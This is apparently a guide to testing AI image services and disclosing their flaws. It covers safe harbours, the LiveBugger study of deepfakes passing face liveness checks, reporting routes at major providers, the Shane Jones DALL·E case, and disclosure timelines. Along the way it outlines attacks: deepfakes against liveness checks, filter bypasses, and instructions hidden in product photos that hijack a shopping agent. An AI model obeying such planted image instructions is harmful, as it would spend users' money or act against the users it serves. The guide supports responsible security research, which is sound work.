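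A cloud customer whose account is suspended may lose more than access to the image service, because the same account may hold a website or years of research data. Using a separate account for testing limits the damage. Opening another account after a ban may not count as circumvention in the Copyright Office's view, but the provider can still treat it as a breach of contract, and the researcher will find it harder to argue good faith.

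### What a safe harbour covers

Computer-misuse law depends on authorisation, which a provider can grant for its own systems. In the safe harbour for its bug bounty programme, GitHub treats research that follows the policy as "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and California's computer-crime law. It also promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations, and grants a limited exemption from its site rules.

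Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of disclosure policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. The conditions vary. IBM (2025) requires testers to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM itself. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakens their promise of protection when a finding embarrasses them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the platform's guide for companies and researchers, advises that a company should not decide this alone and that, once protection applies, the company may not remove it retroactively.

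Even a generous safe harbour does not protect a tester from every objection or legal action. If a bank uses a provider's liveness check, the provider can authorise tests of the check but not of the bank's app, so the bank could still object. A person whose photograph the tester used without permission could also object. The provider can promise not to call the police, but it cannot bind a prosecutor or a foreign data-protection authority.

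Under HackerOne's system, adopting a safe harbour also doesn't add any product to a programme's scope, so a company could welcome AI research in general and still leave its image service out.

### Proposals for broader protection

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing safe harbours were too narrow because they mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised account access. The group wanted protection for research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits, and proposed two voluntary commitments.

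The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

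The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, deals with account suspensions. A company would make reasonable efforts to avoid penalising researchers' accounts. It would also explain its decisions, hear appeals and reinstate accounts it had closed unfairly. To tell researchers from attackers, it could let universities or non-profits approve people in advance and give them traceable access keys. The approving institution would be responsible for any misuse. A company unwilling to let outsiders approve researchers could at least offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

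More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a model text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers against third-party claims. It applies only to systems the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's guide, it covers safety bypasses, unintended outputs and "robustness issues". Robustness issues probably include adversarial examples, so a tester could be protected even if the provider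 disputes that a wrong label is a vulnerability.

New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so the AI version mainly covers the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

Providers have reason to be careful about exempting researchers from their filters, because attackers may send identical queries and benefit too. Some providers prefer to control who tests and how. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its testing network by application, and that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the actions needed to prove a flaw. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to avoid harm to its customers.

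Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects conduct, which is judged afterwards, so anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which also come afterwards, but less convincing for suspending accounts. If a provider leaves an account open while someone uses it to produce abusive images, a later investigation does not undo the harm. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it could favour those who are well connected, which is one of the problems the proposal was meant to solve.

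### How the LiveBugger study limited harm

LiveBugger is a framework for testing liveness checks with deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures or videos of a real person. Li, Wang and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in *Seeing is Living?* (2022). They used it on services from six large Chinese vendors and then on several from other countries. They assumed that the attacker had one photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service.

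The framework first established which defences a service had, partly by sending it test videos. It then generated fakes with six existing deepfake methods and measured how many passed the liveness check, any deepfake detector and the comparison with the victim's face. The main results, for fakes that passed every stage, were as follows:

| What the check asks for | Vendors tested | Reported success of the most effective fakes |
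|---|---|---|
| A still photograph | 5 | Over 95% at two vendors |
| A short silent video | 5 | Over 40% at every vendor, over 90% at one |
| A video of the user reading out digits | 4 | Over 60% at one vendor |
| A video of the user making set movements | 2 | Up to 80% at one vendor |

Reading digits aloud added little security at most vendors. One vendor advertised a check that lip movements matched the sound, yet accepted videos in which the lips did not move. Another vendor's check blocked every attack until the researchers used videos with matching lip movements.

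At two vendors, fake photographs passed more often than genuine ones (78% against 68% at one, and 56% against 42% at the other). The comparison somewhat favours the fakes, because the researchers built them on pictures they already knew would pass, whereas the genuine photographs were a random sample. The services also treated genuine users unequally. At one vendor, 78% of women's real videos passed the liveness stage but only 46% of men's. All these figures predate the paper's publication in 2022. Deepfakes and the defences against them have changed since, so the figures don't show how well any vendor's check works now.

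The researchers paid for access to the commercial services and followed the official instructions. They kept their query rate within the recommended limit to avoid disrupting normal service. The faces came from two public research collections, and the researchers sent the images directly to the services, so they never opened fake accounts in the names of the celebrities pictured.

The researchers then tested four real apps that relied on these services: an airline app, an insurance app, a financial app and a city's citizen card app. Each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. The researchers attacked only accounts that five volunteers had registered and authorised them to attack. The fakes got past the face check in all four apps. The researchers reported the results to the vendors, who acknowledged them. The paper does not name the vendors or the apps.

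These safeguards are a good model for protecting users, though they did not settle every question of permission. A volunteer can consent to an attack on their own account but cannot authorise a test of an airline's systems, and the paper's discussion of ethics doesn't mention permission from the app companies. The public datasets raise a similar problem. One contains more than 600,000 images collected from social media, and the people who posted them did not agree to their use in deepfakes. Li, Wang and colleagues call the use of such datasets legitimate and common in face research. It is certainly common, but a research group starting today could avoid this problem by using volunteers for the whole study, or artificial faces where the test does not need a real identity.

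### Faces, illegal images and other customers' data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow the person to be identified, as a face-verification service does. The regulation then gives it special protection, and explicit consent is one of the few grounds for using it. Volunteers should know that their pictures will go to the provider, which may keep copies that the researcher cannot delete.

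Some images, most clearly sexual images of children, are illegal to possess whatever the reason. A researcher cannot lawfully collect them to test a moderation service, and asking an image generator to make them can also be a crime. As Longpre and colleagues note, a company's safe harbour protects against civil claims but not criminal liability.

A tester can usually demonstrate a moderation bypass with lawful pictures from another category that the service blocks, such as weapons. This gives the provider good reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the method works on illegal images. If an image generator unexpectedly produces illegal material, the tester should stop and take legal advice before saving, copying or sending anything. Even attaching the picture to a report could count as distribution. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting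 AI flaws and found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one, the AI Incident Database.

The third limit is other customers' data. A researcher who suspects that one customer can open another's uploaded photographs can test this with two of their own accounts, if the provider allows it. If a stranger's picture appears anyway, the rules proposed by Longpre and colleagues require the researcher to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies. Opening more pictures to measure the leak would be a mistake, because American prosecutors still pursue people who knowingly open other users' files.

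### Before the first query

1. Read the provider's current disclosure policy, check that it covers the exact product and kind of test, and save a dated copy.
2. Compare the planned test with the service terms. If the safe harbour does not waive a clause that forbids it, ask the provider for written permission.
3. List everyone else whose systems the test will reach, such as a bank that uses the service, and get their permission too.
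4. Check the law in the tester's country and the provider's, with a lawyer's help if the test involves faces or could reach anyone else's data.
5. Use a separate account with nothing else in it, and set limits on the rate and total number of queries.
6. Choose pictures that are lawful to possess and upload, and get written consent from anyone whose face or account the test uses.
7. Decide in advance what will end the test, such as a stranger's data, an illegal image or signs that the service is slowing down.

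## Finding the right recipient and writing the report

A researcher who finds a flaw in an image service can usually contact one of several teams at the provider. Security teams handle problems such as stolen data and hijacked accounts, safety or abuse teams handle harmful uses of a product that otherwise works, and product teams collect ordinary complaints about quality. A wrong label could belong with any of the three, depending on what it lets someone do.

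### Reporting routes at the large providers

A single panel reviews both security and abuse reports submitted to Google's AI programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google wants users to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the reporting function inside each product. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that such reports should name the model and describe the context. The reward programme still covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information, such as a picture that makes an assistant forward someone's email. Google Cloud has a separate programme, so anyone who finds a flaw in Cloud Vision should check which of the two covers it.

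Microsoft accepts nearly all reports through the researcher portal of the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). Under the 2026 rules of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, finders can also report harmful content there by selecting "AI derived harm", but these reports normally earn no bounty. The main exception is sexual material involving children, which the MSRC cannot accept. Microsoft directs those reports to the product's reporting function or to Microsoft's Report a Concern page.

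Where to report a flaw to Amazon depends on which part of the company runs the product. For Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, *Vulnerability Reporting* directs reports to a disclosure programme on HackerOne and gives an email address for those outside the programme's scope. Amazon's online shop has its own web form and HackerOne programme, according to *Report a Security Issue*. A flaw in Rekognition, Amazon's image-labelling service, would therefore go to AWS, while a flaw in the shop's photo search would go to the retail team.

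OpenAI has two bounty programmes on the Bugcrowd platform. The older one covers security. The second, which opened in March 2026, covers safety and abuse problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an attacker's text taking control of a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms. Someone who gets the image generator to draw a forbidden picture would therefore normally use OpenAI's separate form for reporting content.

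| Provider | Security flaw | Safety or abuse | Bad output or poor quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI or Cloud reward programme | AI reward programme | Reporting function in the product |
| Microsoft | MSRC portal | MSRC portal, marked "AI derived harm" | Feedback button in the product |
| Amazon Web Services | Disclosure programme on HackerOne | AWS security email, if outside the programme's scope | Customer support |
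| OpenAI | Security programme on Bugcrowd | Safety programme on Bugcrowd | Content report form |

Adobe has long taken security reports through HackerOne, and Alibaba through its own Security Response Center. Both are security channels, so anyone reporting a jailbreak or a wrong label should ask whether the team handles model behaviour before sending the details.

### Reports sent to the wrong team

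At best, the provider passes a misdirected report on. OpenAI's two triage teams may move a report from one programme to the other. A provider may also close the report and tell the finder to go elsewhere, or leave it with a team that cannot change the product.

It is easy to send a report to the wrong recipient. Longpre and colleagues report in the FLARE-AI paper that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of flaw, and that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. They think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks appear on social media.

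When the right channel is unclear, a finder should use the security channel if the flaw harms anyone other than the person exploiting it. The finder should ask in the report which team will be responsible for the problem, and should keep the case number. If the provider closes the case as out of scope, the finder can send the same report to the safety or product team and quote that number. If a provider has no channel, as was the case for 36% of the AI vendors in one survey, CERT/CC may be able to reach someone there.

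### The Shane Jones case

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried most of these routes in 2023 and 2024. He had been testing DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer, in his own time and believed he had found a way past some of its safeguards.

On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers about the problem, and they instructed him to report it to Microsoft's internal security desk as well. According to GeekWire, the desk replied the same day that it monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, suggested he give feedback on OpenAI's website, and closed the case. He submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December. After five days without a reply, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3. He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its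 removal.

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On 30 January, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. He called the images an example of the abuse he had feared, but did not show that anyone had used his technique to make them.

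Both companies rejected his technical claim. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image generators. It said it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because the report concerned an OpenAI product. It also said a senior product leader had passed on his feedback. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

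The two sides may have been talking about different safeguards. OpenAI described several layers, including filtered training data, classifiers that steer the model, and a check on every finished image. A technique could get past one layer and be blocked by the next. But Jones wrote that the vulnerability let people create violent images, which suggests that no layer stopped them. Neither side described the technique publicly, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

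His later complaint was different and easier to check. In letters of 6 March 2024 to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Jones wrote that Copilot Designer produced harmful images even from harmless requests. For example, the words "car accident" sometimes produced an image of a sexualised woman beside the wreck. He sent the board more than 200 examples. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 could produce suggestive images that users had not asked for. Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least to warn users and raise the app's age rating.

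Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, also wrote that he had sent these reports to an Office of Responsible AI email address that reached five employees and provided no tracking number. He said a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. According to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels".

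Soon afterwards, Microsoft blocked some of the prompt terms that had produced offensive pictures, including "pro-choice" and "four twenty". GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* presents this as a response to Jones, but Microsoft attributed the change to continuous monitoring and adjustment.

Jones was an employee, so his case is weak evidence of how Microsoft treats outside researchers, but it shows how a report can fail when it concerns one company's model inside another company's product. He could at least file the "car accident" pictures through Microsoft's current portal, though they might fall outside its category for sexual content, which covers sexual violence, exploitation and graphic material.

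### App, model or image library

Copilot Designer had two companies behind it, and many image services have more. For example, a photo-editing app might send pictures to a model hosted by a cloud company. The cloud company may have licensed the model from another developer, and may shrink each picture with an open-source library that thousands of other products use. A flaw could be in the app, the cloud service, the model or the library, and only whoever maintains the faulty part can properly repair it.

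Such arrangements are common. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from Anthropic, Mistral and others, as CyberScoop notes. A flaw in one model could recur across dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

A finder can often narrow down the location with a few comparisons, provided that each test is permitted:

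- Send the picture to the model directly as well as through the app. If only the app fails, its settings, instructions or filters are the likely cause.
- Try the same model at another host. If it fails there too, suspicion moves to the model's original developer.
- Shrink the picture on your own computer before sending it. If the effect disappears, the service's shrinking step may be at fault. You can then test the suspected library locally without touching anyone's service.

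These comparisons don't prove the cause, because two hosts may run different versions of a model or use different filters. Jones told the Associated Press that the core problem was in DALL·E, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the outputs he had seen in Copilot Designer. Even if he was right about the model, Microsoft could have reduced the harm by adding similar safeguards to its product.

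### Whom to tell first

A finder should normally report a flaw first to the company that runs the service where they found it. That company has the logs, knows who uses the service, and can often block the attack while somebody else prepares a full repair. If the service is a small firm's app on Google Cloud, the report should go to that firm first. As of March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* did not authorise tests of customers' apps.

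Once a comparison suggests that the flaw is in the model or the library, the finder should also tell its developer or maintainers. Provider rules can change who should be told first. Under its Copilot programme, Microsoft accepts reports of flaws in the service's third-party and open-source components if they affect its security, but asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. A finder who cannot tell whether a flaw is in OpenAI's model or elsewhere in Copilot should show Microsoft the effect in Copilot, and also report it to OpenAI if the same input has that effect in an OpenAI product.

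One good reason to tell several companies at the same time is that the flaw affects all their services, so warning only one leaves the others' users exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the finder cannot expect the first recipient to pass the warning on.

The other reason is that one company's fix would reveal the flaw. If the maintainers of an open-source image library publish a fix, attackers can read it and work out what was wrong. Cloud companies that use the library need time to update before that happens.

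Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the finder should tell only those who can fix the flaw or protect users. The finder should also tell each recipient who else has the report and what publication date is proposed. If more than a handful of companies need the report, CERT/CC is a sensible choice to coordinate, since it already accepts AI cases.

### What the report should contain

Triage teams receive many poor reports, so a good one should let a stranger reproduce the failure without writing back. For an image flaw, it needs the following:

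- The original files. Many adversarial examples depend on tiny differences in colour, and an image-scaling attack depends on the exact position of individual pixels. Screenshots, messaging apps and some upload forms recompress or resize pictures, which can destroy the effect. Put the files in a ZIP archive and include a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that the recipient can confirm that nothing has changed.
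- Control images. Include the unaltered picture and the service's answer to it. Otherwise the service may simply be bad at that picture, as Microsoft's was with many of Goodman's cats. A second control with a similar amount of random noise helps to show that the particular alteration matters.
- The date, time and time zone of each test, because the provider may since have replaced the model.
- The endpoint (the exact address or product that received the picture), the region, any visible version number and all settings. Longpre and colleagues point out that customers can reach a model such as Claude through a website, an API or another company's product, and that most reporting forms ask only for its name.
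- A conversation or request ID, if the service gives one. For its workplace assistant, Microsoft asks finders to put the ID in both a product feedback entry and the portal report, which lets staff connect the two.
- The number of attempts and successes, with the failures included. Say how you chose the pictures.
- The harmed party. Describe a realistic use in which someone other than the attacker loses money, privacy or protection.
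- A suggested remedy. OpenAI may reward an otherwise unlisted flaw if there is a direct path to user harm and the report offers "actionable, discrete remediation steps".
- The names of others who have the report, and any plan to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans were critical for setting priorities, yet among the forms in their survey only CERT/CC's and Google's asked about them.

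Fixing a flaw may not require retraining the model. In 2026, AWS fixed a flaw in a hosted agent service by having its servers reject a certain kind of content in incoming requests. Customers did not have to do anything, according to a bulletin that credited the two people who reported the flaw (AWS, 2026). A report on an image service might similarly propose a limit on attempts or a confirmation step, but should present it only as a suggestion.

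A report about the shopping agent might open: "On 3 September 2026, a seller's altered photograph made the agent buy the wrong camera in 14 of 20 attempts. With the unaltered photograph, this happened in none of 20. The buyer loses the purchase price. Asking the buyer to confirm each order would prevent the loss." This invented example gives a triager the effect, the control, the victim and a possible fix before the technical details.

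### How many attempts are enough?

OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. An instruction hidden in a product photograph would probably count as agent hijacking. If the attack succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 70%, but with so few attempts the true rate could still be below 50%.

A confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates and works well with small samples. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

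(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. The interval includes 50%, so the true rate could plausibly be below OpenAI's threshold. If 28 of 40 attempts succeed, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 55% to 82% and excludes 50%.

| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Includes 50%? |
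|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | Yes |
| 28 | 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% | No |

The interval is an illustration, not OpenAI's test. OpenAI gives the 50% figure without a minimum number of attempts or a statistical method, and might well accept 14 out of 20. The calculation helps a finder decide whether more attempts are worthwhile. At an observed rate of 60%, the interval would exclude 50% only after roughly 100 attempts.

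The control attempts need the same caution, because no failures in 20 tries with the unaltered photograph gives an interval for the failure rate from zero to about 16%. The agent might still occasionally buy the wrong camera without any attack.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the finder fixed their number in advance. A finder who tries 30 pictures and reports only the best one will overstate the success rate. The finder can avoid this by choosing the picture first and then counting a fresh set of attempts. If a classifier always returns the same answer for the same file, repeating the test 40 times adds almost no information. Testing 40 different pictures, each altered by the same method, would show whether the method works in general.

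### FLARE-AI and reports to several companies

Reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their open-source reporting system, FLARE-AI, lets a finder write one report and send it to several recipients.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. The person reporting first states whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the case involves sexual material about children. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

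The finder can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers. It comes in a structured format that other organisations' software can read, and can include reproduction steps, session IDs, evidence files and a publication plan. FLARE-AI then suggests developers, coordinators and public incident databases that might need it. Finders who want an embargo should check this list carefully, because although FLARE-AI is designed to give incident databases only the public information, even a short public description may be enough for an attacker to work out where to look.

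The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 to develop the system, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team responded to their difficulties with changes such as an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model, and a description box for each uploaded file. The box is useful for image flaws because the altered picture and its control may look identical.

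These sessions tested only whether people could use the form. They did not measure whether it gets more flaws reported or fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. At the launch on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is designed for general-purpose AI, so it may suit a vision-language model better than a specialist liveness check. For now, a finder can use it to prepare a complete report and find possible recipients, but should still send the report through each provider's own channel and keep the acknowledgements.

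## Setting a disclosure timeline and dealing with slow or silent providers

A finder who reports a flaw should tell the provider when they plan to publish. Without a date, the provider can delay the fix indefinitely, and the finder has no agreed point at which to stop waiting. The two best-known disclosure periods, 45 and 90 days, come from conventional security, where teams designed them mainly for installed software. Parts of both make little sense for an image service that runs on the provider's own machines.

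### CERT/CC's 45 days

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the vendors had a patch. Some critics thought this was too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

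CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a disclosure period of 45 days. CERT/CC considers this a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC tells vendors its publication plan in advance and posts their statements even when the vendors disagree with its assessment.

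The start of the 45 days is slightly ambiguous. In its policy, CERT/CC counts from the initial report, but in its advice to reporters it counts from its own first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference matters to a finder who has spent two months writing to a provider before asking CERT/CC for help.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team normally publishes on day 90.

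Vendors get a 14-day grace period if they commit to releasing a fix within that time. In that case the details come out by day 120 at the latest. The deadline shrinks to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The team has rarely departed from these rules. It lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases, the longest being 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set the timing. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The record under deadlines looks much better. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 vulnerabilities. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch.

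These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline, because vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also benefits from Google's reputation. The team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. A student who writes to a provider about a mislabelled photograph can set the same 90 days but should not expect the same attention.

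In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The trial is meant to help companies that build on someone else's component (Willis, 2025). A phone maker, for example, may not know that a chip supplier has a fix for it to pass on. Project Zero releases no technical details at this stage, and Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Security expert Bruce Schneier expressed "mixed feelings" about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025). The trial continued into 2026, when Project Zero opened a second tracking page for that year's reports.

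Other organisations have chosen different periods. The security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days and grants no extensions under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. No period written specifically for AI flaws seems to have gained comparable acceptance by October 2026. The closest is the usual 90 days in the safe harbour that Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024, but they took that number from conventional security.

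### What changes when nobody installs a patch

The 30 days for patch adoption have little purpose for most hosted services, because customers receive fixes automatically. A finder could therefore publish soon after confirming that the fix works. The 30 days may still be useful if the provider lets customers keep using an older version of the model, or if the flaw is in an open-source image library and other companies have to install the fix themselves.

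A common argument for publishing quickly after a fix also does not apply to hosted services. Attackers study patches to work out what was wrong, so withholding the details from defenders achieves little. For this reason, Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure. A hosted service gives attackers no patch to study, and at most they may notice that its responses have changed. The provider can fix the flaw quietly, which is safer, but customers may then never learn they were exposed unless the finder publishes.

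Early notice is harder to justify. Willis concedes that it may create "unwelcome noise" for vendors whose flaws nobody else can fix, which describes most providers of image services. A marketplace warned about its moderation service could send more pictures to human reviewers, but it would need to know which ones. The notice might help attackers more. Google Project Zero argues that attackers learn almost nothing from the announcement of a flaw in, say, Android's media software, because all complex software has flaws. But if a small company sells only a liveness check, naming the product narrows the search considerably, and attackers can easily test it.

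The provider still needs the main period to reproduce the flaw, fix it and test the fix. How long this takes depends on the fix. Limiting the number of attempts at a liveness check might take days, whereas retraining the model behind it could take months. A finder can therefore propose two dates, an early one for a temporary protection and a later one for the lasting fix.

### A calendar for a report sent on 1 March

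Suppose a research group reports a flaw in an image service on 1 March 2026 and says it will publish after 90 days. It also wants to present the work at ACM CCS, a large academic conference on computer security. The conference dates below come from ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*, but the preprint (a version of the paper that the group posts online itself) is invented.

| Date | Days since the report | Event | Are the details public? |
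|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The group reports the flaw | No |
| 15 April | 45 | CERT/CC's usual period would end | No, unless CERT/CC has the case and publishes |
| 29 April | 59 | The group submits its paper | No, reviewers keep it confidential |
| 30 May | 90 | The announced deadline passes | The group may now publish |
| 1 June | 92 | The group posts a preprint | Yes |
| 17 July | 138 | The conference announces its decision | Already public |
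| 13 September | 196 | Final copy is due | Already public |
| 15 November | 259 | The conference begins and the paper is officially published | Already public |

The embargo ends when the preprint is posted, because the preprint is the first document that gives outsiders the details. The final-copy date is only the organisers' deadline for the finished file and has no effect on secrecy. If the group had posted the preprint on the day it submitted the paper, it would have broken its promise by releasing the details 31 days early.

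If the group posted no preprint and waited for the talk, the provider would have 259 days instead of 90. That might suit the provider and the group, but customers would spend another five and a half months without a warning. Waiting would also make the disclosure date depend on reviewers. If they rejected the paper, the group would have to find another conference or another reason to publish. It is better to set the embargo according to the flaw and its repair, and schedule the paper around that.

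Submitting a paper also carries some risk of a leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that intruders had downloaded about 500 PDF files and attachments from HotCRP, the website that handled its submissions. A group whose paper describes an unrepaired flaw should therefore leave working attack files out of its submission where it can. ACM CCS normally expects authors to give reviewers their code and data, but it accepts responsible disclosure as a reason to withhold them if the authors explain this in an appendix.

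### The split-image disclosure

Researchers who studied split-image inputs to vision-language models in 2026 reportedly told OpenAI and Google about their findings, proposed a delay of about 90 days and tied the release to ACM CCS 2026. Neither company had replied by the time the researchers wrote the paper. Such a plan can produce two different release dates. Here they match only if the companies received the report around 17 August, 90 days before the conference.

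A preprint explaining the method and showing examples of harmful output was online by early October, more than five weeks before the conference. If the researchers had promised to withhold only their code, they may well have kept to the plan, but the delay then protected the companies much less than "90 days" suggests. A proposal to a provider should state whether the embargo covers the idea, the examples or only the code.

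The lack of a reply is also weak evidence of how the companies handled the report. Either company could have replied after the researchers finished writing, or changed its model without telling them.

### When the provider does not answer

Silence is a familiar problem for people who report AI flaws. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and co-authors found that a single invisible character could disrupt various commercial language models, but got little response from the vendors they contacted. Most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time. These were text systems, and it is unclear from this second-hand summary whether the reports reached the right teams. Still, the case suggests that finders should plan for silence from the start, even though some providers respond well, as Li and colleagues found in 2019.

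The first step is a reminder that quotes the case number and repeats the publication date. The provider's policy may help decide when to send it, since 65% of policies that mention AI state a response time. If no response time is stated, two weeks is reasonable for an ordinary flaw. An automatic receipt shouldn't count as a reply, because it doesn't show that anyone has read the report.

If the reminder fails, the finder should try another channel, such as the safety team instead of the security desk. Shane Jones gave OpenAI five days before publishing his letter, far less than a large company normally gets. Silence over such a short time could simply mean that nobody had read his message yet.

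CERT/CC can then try to reach the provider. It first tries to verify the report and decides whether to help, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It gives the vendor the finder's name unless the finder asks it not to, so finders who fear a suspended account may want to ask. Finders should also check whether they have signed a non-disclosure agreement before sharing anything.

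Involving CERT/CC may change the disclosure date. If the group in the example asked for help on 15 April and CERT/CC first contacted the provider on 20 April, 45 days would end on 4 June, five days after the deadline the group had already announced. CERT/CC can negotiate another date with the reporter, so the two should agree on one at the start. CERT/CC can also decline a valid report because the severity is low or it lacks the staff, so a finder with a misclassification that harms nobody very directly should have another plan.

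If nothing else works, the finder can publish. CERT/CC notes that some reporters do this after notifying the vendor. Sending the provider a draft about a week before publication gives it a last chance to correct mistakes or ask for a short delay.

### Requests for more time and refusals to fix

When a provider asks for more time, Project Zero's rule for the grace period is a useful test because it requires the provider to commit to a date. If the provider in the example writes on 25 May that a retrained model will go live on 10 June, the group loses little by waiting 11 days beyond its deadline. If the provider asks for "a few more months" and offers no date, the group should ask what has delayed the work and what will protect customers in the meantime.

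A long delay can still be right if the only lasting repair is to retrain a large model, because a fixed deadline cannot speed up the training. Meanwhile, the provider could limit attempts or warn its customers, and a finder can reasonably make an extension conditional on such a step.

When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Google Project Zero publishes the technical details and marks the case "WontFix". It reasons that if the vendor doesn't regard something as a security problem, the finder can discuss it publicly like any other bug. This encourages vendors to assess reports carefully. VulnCheck also warns that its timeline may lapse if a vendor does not intend to act.

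This reasoning works less well for AI. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with developers about how severe a flaw is, but such disagreement is normal with jailbreaks and adversarial examples. A provider may also reject a report for reasons unrelated to the harm. "Out of scope" may mean that the programme does not pay for this kind of flaw, that another team handles it, or that nobody knows how to fix it. The finder should ask which is meant before treating the answer as permission to publish everything, because the flaw can still harm people after the provider rejects the report.

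### Regulators and the Cyber Resilience Act

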